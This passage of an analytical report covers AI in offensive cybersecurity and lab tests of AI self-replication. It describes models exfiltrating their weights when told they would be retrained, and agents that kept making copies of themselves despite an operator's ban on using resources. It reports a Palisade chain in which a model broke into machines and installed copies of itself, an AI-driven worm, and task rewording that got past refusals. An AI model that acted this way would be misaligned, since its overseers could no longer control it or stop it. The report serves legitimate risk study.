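The finders disagree about how much the models did. Wiz said that one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months, and it gave much of the credit to its parent company's model. Austin said he had used no special models or tools and warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Daniel Card, a security consultant, pointed out in an interview for ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person had decided where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004. Calif's account seems safer to generalise from, because Calif had less to gain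 from praising the models than Google or OpenAI did.

### Checking and patching

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone confirms it, fixes it and gets them to install the fix. Anthropic publishes a running count for its open-source scan. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May figures on a security mailing list, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, follows the later ones. The last two rows exclude reports that Anthropic withdrew or marked as duplicates.

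| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws | Reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| September | About 26,000 | About 2,300 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | About 5,100 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws and recorded 15 more fixes. VulnCheck stresses that maintainers had fixed only 217 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, or about 0.6%. That figure is a little unfair to maintainers because it includes flaws they hadn't heard about. They had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

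In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably issued fixes without a public notice, which Anthropic could easily miss. And its reports were adding to the load of maintainers who already had too many reports. The first reason no longer applies, because by late August 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if every fix in the September count belonged to that group, recorded fixes would cover fewer than 13% of it. Unrecorded fixes could make the true share higher, but it's hard to know by how much.

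Anthropic also said that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average leaves out bugs that are still unpatched, because their patch times aren't yet known.

The first shortage is of people who can check reports. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, and it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves.

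This moves the work to the maintainers, and for some the results don't justify the effort. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. These results don't refute Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because that rate comes from reports that reviewers have assessed, and curl is a single, unusually well-tested program. But they suggest that a maintainer who accepts unchecked reports should expect a much lower share of real findings.

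Duplicates also rose, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic may simply have started marking them in bulk. The rise might also be an early sign that new searches are finding the same flaws again, in which case a given amount of extra compute will find fewer new flaws in these projects than it did in the spring.

AI-generated reports from other people add to the problem. The PHP Foundation (2026), which funds work on the language, wrote in May that many projects had seen a drastic increase in vulnerability reports, and that many were lazily generated and hid the legitimate ones. Rewards may explain some of this increase. Through YesWeHack, a site that pays people for finding flaws, FFmpeg offers €500 for a low-severity flaw and €5,000 for a critical one. With compute at $48 per finding, a reporter can make money even if most submissions fail, while the maintainer has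 to read them all.

The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Its director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters that PHP receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, while the number of contributors hasn't doubled (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, The Straits Times). She also said AI had made programmers more efficient, so not all of the extra load is waste. Reports that include proof are far easier to handle. In *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), the foundation's new security engineer describes making test cases that reproduce each AI finding, then letting each project's maintainers decide whether it is a security flaw, an ordinary bug or a mistake.

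Companies that search their own code avoid much of this delay because they don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to act. Anthropic says that customers used its Claude Security tool, with the publicly available Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It doesn't say how serious those flaws were, but the contrast suggests that the main shortage is of people with the authority and time to accept fixes, and that models can already help write them.

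### Getting the fix installed

PHP's developers released a patch 71 days after Calif's first report. Protos reports that the official patch covered only version 8.2 and later, while 27% of PHP sites still ran version 7 and 7.7% ran version 5. Tom's Hardware reports that a much higher share, 73% of installations, ran unsupported versions. Protos's figure is easier to trust because it is broken down by version, but it still means that over a third of sites had no official fix. Some suppliers adapted the patch for older versions. Card told ITPro that people who rented space on a shared server had to wait for its owner to install a fix. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said many teams struggled to confirm that they were safe afterwards.

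WordPress could deliver its fix faster in July because it controls how its sites update. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress turned on forced automatic updates for affected versions on the day it released the patch. This speed mattered because two other companies had worked out the full attack before Searchlight Cyber published its account three days after the patch. The WordPress and PHP flaws both let an attacker run code without a password, and AI helped find both. Much of the difference in how quickly users got a fix probably came from how each project delivers updates.

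### Whether attackers could do the same

These searches are often cited as proof of what attackers can now do. Much of that argument holds for open-source software, because an attacker can download the same code and search it on a private machine without anyone's permission. Kues worked from a clean public copy of WordPress and told the model to avoid records of past changes, so the discovery didn't depend on WordPress's cooperation. The argument is weaker for Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs, because outsiders don't normally have the source code of a company's internal systems.

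Restricted access to models is only a partial barrier to attackers. Outsiders can't use Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of the hacking challenges in Kassianik and colleagues' tests until OpenAI had verified the account holder. Anthropic also lifts some safeguards for security professionals whose identity it has checked. But a request to audit a program looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so an AI developer can't block attackers' requests without also hindering defenders. An attacker who is refused can wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities, which would take 4 to 7 months if open-weight models lag as far behind in this work as they do on AISI's hacking tests.

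It is less clear how much expertise an attacker needs. Most of the people in these accounts were professionals with good tools. Natural 20 repeats Anthropic's story of engineers without security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is a company's anecdote about its own product, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. Still, it is the only evidence here about beginners, and it suggests that skill may not remain a barrier.

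Defenders count every flaw, including those an attacker couldn't use on a victim's machine. With PHP2Shell, for example, taking control requires knowing the exact version and build of PHP that the target runs, according to Tom's Hardware. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two. Most of the others may be of little use to criminals, or patches may have come first. In either case, the number of suspected flaws, in the tens of thousands, is a poor measure of the opportunities for attack.

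The published searches overstate the attacker's work in one respect, because an attacker doesn't write careful reports, wait for a volunteer or worry about breaking someone's extension. Compute is therefore likely to be a larger share of an attacker's costs than of a defender's. Cheaper compute should help the attacker more, at least until defenders can check and install fixes as cheaply as they now find flaws.

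## What has been observed of attackers using AI

Most evidence about criminals and spies who use AI comes from companies that catch some of them. Google can see misuse of its Gemini models, and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do. Neither company can see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private machine, so published cases probably under-represent attackers who use one that way. The companies also choose what to publish, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones it found rather than typical misuse.

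### Zero-days

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal actors had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a browser. It worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password.

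Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. The script had detailed help menus, textbook formatting, and many explanatory comments like those in a programming tutorial. It also included an official-looking severity score for the flaw, which Google judged a model had made up.

These signs are stronger evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the flaw, because a person could have spotted the flaw and then asked a chatbot for the code. The type of flaw gives Google's view some further support. The developer had written an exception into the login code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Traditional search tools tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and dangerous operations, but a model can find them by reading the code, as can a careful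 person.

According to Google's summary, the criminals only planned to use the exploit, and Google's discovery "may have prevented" its use. Some press accounts, including HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, give the impression that criminals had already attacked people with it, and the preceding sentence in Google's summary also describes an actor "using" it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with successful use. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and reported no victims.

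Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has more direct evidence of automated searching, because Anthropic could see the requests that attackers sent to Claude. The report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had agents examining network device software around the clock. The agents guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit, tried it on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory, and revised it until it worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

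Defenders search in much the same way, making many attempts that each take little compute and using an automatic test to discard the failures. Anthropic calls the dozen findings only "possible" zero-days and doesn't say how much compute the search used. The group tried to break into the same kinds of device at several government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the group used the new flaws in those attempts.

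In another of Anthropic's cases, from the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw that gave administrator access without a password, then used the exploit to break into at least four websites. The flaw fits the description of a zero-day, though Anthropic doesn't call it one. Anthropic doesn't say whether the activist or Claude found the flaw.

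### Turning patches into attacks

A later issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published with Mandiant on 16 November, describes a more fully automated system. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system, called exploit_agent, was connected to several leading models and others that ran locally. When the makers of a popular web application announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the code before and after the patch, looked for the flaw that had been fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop.

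The software's makers had already found and fixed these flaws, so the system was doing n-day work rather than discovery. Laboratory tests had also suggested that n-day work would benefit first from cheap compute. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* relays Google's explanation that a model working on a patched flaw can concentrate on a few sources, such as the code before and after the patch, the release notes and other people's research, whereas a search for zero-days has to cover much more.

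Google based its account largely on what was on the server, which held the software, data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. A comment in Russian described the keys for the AI models as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The victim data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* and Rediff both cover the findings at length, but neither mentions a break-in that investigators traced from a patch to stolen data, a number of victims or a success rate. The stolen data shows that somebody broke into real organisations, but some of it could have come from guessed passwords or from a person working by hand. The word "pilot" suggests that the operator was still testing the system.

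*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) therefore gives a firmer impression than the evidence on the server supports. It is safer to say that someone built a system that could attack without supervision and that Google judged they had used it that way.

The speed of other attacks is easier to establish than the part AI played in them. In August, PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, disclosed two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Four days later, an attacker began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, according to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic. In one case, the attacker took control of the victim's network within minutes of getting in. TechRadar reports that the attacker "likely" used AI to write and test the exploits and to list targets. However,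 Rediff notes that security researchers had working exploits within a day of the disclosure, so an attack after four days does not prove that AI was used.

Google also saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. This is the clearest observed example of an attacker using many attempts instead of a few skilled people.

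Attackers can also download their harnesses. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source system of agents meant for authorised security testing, since at least August. Their targets included banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had offered defenders guidance on such tools two weeks earlier. Google has confirmed attacks on live targets with two similar tools, CAIRN and PentAGI. It finds that they "trade stealth for velocity", because they produce conspicuous traffic and leave recognisable traces. That supports AISI's caution about its simulated networks, where an agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm. According to TechRadar, Google expects that espionage groups that need to stay hidden will use these systems selectively.

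Many AI-written exploits don't work. After PHP's developers released the PHP2Shell patches on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, probably written by language models. Defenders still had to check each one while they looked for signs of a real attack. Cheap compute can therefore waste defenders' time even when it produces nothing an attacker can use.

### The rest of the attack

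Anthropic argues that exploit writing gets too much attention and that the risk from AI is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", the steps from choosing a victim to using the stolen data. In November 2025, it described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it said the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including people working alone.

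Attacks by criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, show why these other steps matter. One attacker downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search each for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software supplier and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In a third case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

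Agents also helped attackers to stay hidden. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If they were, the agents rewrote and retested the malware until it was no longer detected. Spies used to have to build a new tool each time defenders learned to recognise an old one. Anthropic thinks that AI can now shift this burden back to defenders, "at least in theory".

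Mandiant saw something similar while investigating a break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who entered an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. Mandiant works from traces left on victims' machines and Anthropic from conversations with its model, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two reports based on the same kind of evidence would be.

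Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. Anthropic can't observe what the same people would have achieved without Claude. The lone activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which is a lot for one person, but there is no similar activist working without AI for comparison.

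Even so, Anthropic's argument fits the economics of cheap compute. Suppose a break-in at a small company succeeds one time in 20 and earns the criminal $2,000, so an attempt earns $100 on average. Small companies are not worth attacking if each attempt costs $500 in skilled labour, but nearly all of them are if it costs $20 in compute. Because small companies and forgotten passwords are so numerous, an attacker who will take any victim can keep adding copies of an agent for a long time before the returns fall.

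All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company says it found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It credits its safeguards, but restricted access and undetected misuse could also contribute. These attackers didn't need the strongest models. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network, so some of the attackers could probably continue with it after Anthropic bans their accounts.

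### What the exploitation figures can show

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of those disclosed during the year. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* reports these figures, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* adds the monthly averages for exploited flaws.

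| Vulnerabilities that Google saw attackers exploit | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Rated high-risk by Google, total | 28 | 75 |

Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. The averages only narrowly support this, since the monthly average rose by about four for n-days and three for zero-days. The rise in zero-days also depends heavily on August, when there were 22. Without August, the average for the eight-month period falls from 11 a month to about 9.4, not far above the 2025 level.

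Neither increase proves that AI helped attackers. The monthly totals are small, so one busy criminal campaign, or one company publishing many fixes at once, can change them noticeably. Google makes this point itself, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Knowing that a flaw was exploited also doesn't reveal whether the attacker used a model, and Google says only that "it is possible" that attackers find AI efficient for analysing patches. Google also warned that its separate count of 90 zero-days for 2025 could include only those that had been detected and disclosed, so better detection would raise the count even if attackers changed nothing.

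More disclosed flaws also give attackers more n-days to choose from, whether or not they use AI. AI has almost certainly contributed to the rise in disclosures, but Epoch AI points out that more people may also have become interested in looking for bugs. AI may therefore have increased the number of attacks indirectly, by helping defenders find flaws.

An AI research agent built by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven. A defender's use of AI thus led to an n-day that attackers could exploit, as the theory of patches and slow updates would predict. Nothing in the case shows that the attackers themselves used AI. Google treats attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

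Flaws that Google attributes to AI tend to be more useful to attackers. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important software and its most sensitive parts.

Independent counts are mixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* finds that 28.93% of the exploited flaws in its 2025 list were attacked on or before the day they were published, and that this share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. A large increase in AI-made zero-days should have raised the share. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which fits Google's suggestion that attackers are turning patches into exploits faster.

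*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit as minus seven days, which means that attacks began a week before the patch on average. This figure can't be compared with VulnCheck's median, because a mean can fall below zero if attackers exploit some flaws long before anyone fixes them, even when they take weeks to exploit most of the others.

Estimates of the share of flaws that attackers exploit differ for similar reasons. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports that attackers exploit 1.3% of AI-discovered flaws, the same share as for all others and more than five times Google's 0.23%. VulnCheck listed nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months, while Google listed 141 in eight months, so the two evidently count different things. The equal rates for AI-discovered and other flaws are more informative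 than either percentage. They suggest that attackers don't especially prefer the flaws AI finds, even though Google rates those flaws as more serious.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI models can't yet find important ones in large numbers, or that attackers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely, given how many researchers are looking. Still, zero-days that agents found in 2026 could take years to appear in these statistics. The exploits in the private collection Ablon and Bogart studied survived 6.9 years on average, and the Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report kept its exploits in a private portfolio.

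### Stolen access to models

None of these attackers is known to have been short of compute, and many didn't pay for it. Criminals break into an organisation's cloud account and run AI models at its expense, which security companies call LLMjacking. Mandiant investigated several such cases in 2026, in financial services, retail, transport and technology. The victim's bill sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

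AISI's simulated network attacks with Opus used 100 million tokens and cost $85 each, so $100,000 would pay for nearly 1,200 of them, or for a hundred searches like the one in which depthfirst found 21 flaws in FFmpeg. Few criminals would need that much, and many of the stolen tokens probably go to ordinary customers who want a cheap chatbot, so the bills are a poor measure of how much compute goes into attacks.

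IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes underground shops called LLM Mixers, which resell access by collecting stolen credentials and spreading their customers' requests across them. Google found prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language markets, where some sellers also offered models with their safeguards disabled. The highest price equals what Anthropic charges for Opus output, so a buyer who pays it presumably wants anonymity more than a discount. Buyers also can't be sure what they are getting. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap "Claude" access, passed the requests to a different model, and stole its customers' own Claude credentials.

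Some attackers get free or nearly free access to AI without stealing it from other users. Google's May report describes tools that automatically open accounts, get past bot checks, use the trial period and then cancel. Other tools pool many accounts, so banning one hardly interrupts the work.

A thief can sell a stolen key, run attacks on it, or make the activity appear under the owner's name, uses that Anthropic calls "loot", "compute" and "cover". The French-speaking activist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, the owner or provider cancelled the stolen credentials after about a day, but a network of hijacked machines had already used them to send millions of requests. Cancelling a key within a day could still be too late to stop an attack that takes three hours.

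The price of compute is already a weak barrier for criminals who can steal access, so a further fall in prices will change little for them. Lower prices will matter more to people who lack the skill or contacts to steal access, and to anyone who wants to run an open-weight model in private. But the trade in stolen access shows that compute still has value to criminals, because nobody would pay for something they could easily get free. A self-copying AI system might also either pay for compute or steal it.

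Access to the best models has proved harder to steal. Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who took production keys from an AI company's testing system, switched to running the attack with those keys, and then targeted about thirty other AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says they all failed.

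## Laboratory tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

An attacker whose agents could copy themselves would no longer have to find and pay for every machine they ran on. An agent might also copy itself without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested for this ability since 2023. They have studied whether an AI system can copy itself when told to, whether it does so without being told, and whether it can take over another machine to hold the copy.

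### The first tests

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, then called ARC Evals, tested four agents built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude for what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent with this ability could make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve its own weights and harness on new machines, and notice when a plan was failing. It didn't have to be able to steal its weights from its developer, because they might already have leaked.

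The agents attempted 12 tasks, all meant to be easier than surviving alone on the internet. One of the simplest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to obtain a consenting student's university login with a deceptive email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions but researched someone else with the student's name. Whenever an agent refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with agreement, so the failures came from a lack of skill rather than from refusals.

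Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate. They also warned that their tests gave little assurance about a next generation of models with, for example, 100 times as much effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, better algorithms alone would provide that increase in 4.2 years, and developers have also been buying more chips.

In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that divides replication into four stages: obtaining compute, obtaining the weights, installing a copy on the new compute, and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20. The scoring is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent with a 7% chance of success on each independent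 attempt would score about 50%.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of these tasks over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best on simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, and worst on installing a copy and keeping access to the machine.

AISI thought models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in sequence and avoid detection. Even without the risk of detection, an agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

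Developers have since given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but dropped that trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### Copying on instruction

By 2025, some systems could complete the whole process if someone supplied the destination. Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai and found that 11 could copy themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). Air and colleagues report that one of the models, the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target machine. A quantised model of that size fits on a high-end consumer graphics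 card.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025) found a similar success rate on a much easier test, in which eight models tried five tasks each and succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts. In one task, the agent only had to duplicate its own program file in the same folder. In others, it could start a harmless script instead of a copy of itself. The test machines had about two gigabytes of memory and one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a capable model, so a "copy" here means a copy of the agent's program. Each model tried each task only once. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 passed two.

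The 65% in *SOCK* and the 70% at Fudan therefore measure very different achievements. Neither test required the agent to obtain a machine. Someone who deliberately releases a self-copying agent can supply the first few machines, but an agent that escapes by accident has to obtain them itself.

### Unprompted copying

By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously in its tests. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this behaviour in a job where extra copies would be useful. They put each agent in charge of an online service running on Kubernetes, software that manages copies of a program across a group of machines. The agent had to keep the response time below 50 milliseconds as the number of user requests rose and fell. Nobody told it to copy itself, but it could use a command that added copies of its own service.

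Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials with each model and measured how often the agent made more copies than the job needed, which they call the overuse rate.

| Model | Trials in which it restored the service | Overuse rate | Copies made in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 100% | 80% | 38 |
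| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 66 |

More than half of the 21 models tested showed a pronounced tendency to make too many copies. The overuse rate does not measure how far a model exceeds the required number. GPT-4o exceeded that number in only one trial but made almost twice as many copies as Claude Sonnet 4, so it must have far exceeded the requirement in that trial.

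This is evidence of poor judgement about resources, which can be expensive. It is only weak evidence that an agent would try to escape, because the agents used a tool their operators had supplied, for its intended purpose, on machines the agents were supposed to manage.

In a more worrying variation, Zhang and colleagues told four models not to consume any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in 20% of trials, down from 90%. But Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, and Qwen3-32B in nine out of ten. The instructions conflicted, since an agent could hardly relieve the overload without using more resources, but an operator would presumably want the agent to obey the ban.

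None of the four models in Zhang and colleagues' load-balancing tests made more copies when threatened with shutdown. This doesn't support their warning that a threat to an agent's survival may provoke aggressive copying. Their other scenario, in which an agent has to keep a service going under threat of termination, tests this more directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a scenario with persistent termination threats and covers newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both studies come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several authors, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the tests.

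Other researchers have provoked models into trying to move their weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Models can evidently behave this way when conditions are designed to provoke it, but nobody knows how often ordinary work creates similar conditions.

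### Breaking into another machine

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to break into a server and install a working copy there. The server ran a small web application with one planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details, take full control of the machine, transfer a model's weights and harness, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. They say nobody had previously shown an AI model breaking into a machine and copying itself there in full.

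The open-weight models installed themselves. The closed models couldn't do this because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters.

| Model | Model it installed | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
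| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The rate without refusals better indicates what someone could do with an open-weight model, because they could train the refusals away or reword the request. Air and colleagues found that describing the task as a hacking exercise or a safety test sometimes avoided a refusal. The developer of a closed model can at least see such requests and ban the account.

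Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing a weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, on another machine. If that copy then attacked a further machine, it would succeed at Qwen3.5-122B's own rate of 19%. The chance of compromising two machines in a row would therefore be about 15% (0.81 × 0.19), compared with 66% (0.81 × 0.81) if Opus 4.6 could install itself. To spread at its full ability, a closed model would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems.

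Most of the progress between versions of Claude came in installing the copy. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse, but only six ended with a copy that answered. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and got 29 copies working. This fits AISI's finding from 2025 that installing a copy was among the hardest stages.

Open-weight models also failed in many runs after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, more than three times as often as it produced a working copy. Air and colleagues attribute most of these later failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for text, "rather than capability limits". A better harness can fix such problems.

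Qwen3.6-27B appears to match GPT-5.4, but the comparison is rough. Qwen3.6-27B had a smaller model to transfer, and a second agent with a fresh memory handled the installation, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session. With 36 runs, GPT-5.4's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The result does show that a model running on a single data-centre card can sometimes complete the whole replication task.

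Air and colleagues set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India to test whether a copy could make another copy. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different security flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

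This run proves that a replication chain is possible, but a single run can't show how often a chain succeeds. If each hop from one machine to the next had a 33% chance of success, as for the first target in the main experiment, all three hops would succeed about once in 27 tries. The researchers also arranged for each machine to find the next one under a familiar name, so no copy had to search for a target.

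### A worm on a simulated company network

A worm is malware that spreads from one machine to another by itself. The WannaCry worm disrupted organisations in 150 countries in 2017, but it relied on one flaw, so patching that flaw was enough to stop it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), a study led by the University of Toronto, describes a prototype worm that works out a different attack for each machine. The prototype used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre card. The researchers withheld the model's name and many other details to make the system harder to rebuild.

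The worm ran 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, such as outdated software, a default password or a careless setting. The worm looked for known types of weakness, not zero-days. On average, it reached half the network in about five days. In one run it compromised 27 machines over five generations of copies.

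The worm made 954 attempts on machines during the experiment. It identified the right weakness in 785 of them (82%), gained an administrator's control in 346 of those (44%), and installed a running copy in 306 of those (88%), so 32% of all attempts succeeded. In most of the failed break-ins, the worm identified the weakness correctly but wrote faulty attack code, so a model that was better at programming would probably do better with the same harness.

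The 88% is higher than the installation rates of most models in Air and colleagues' tests, partly because people had written the installation tools in advance. Without them, the model kept making errors setting up its software on unfamiliar machines. Someone who deliberately builds a worm can supply such tools, whereas an agent that starts copying itself by accident might have to improvise.

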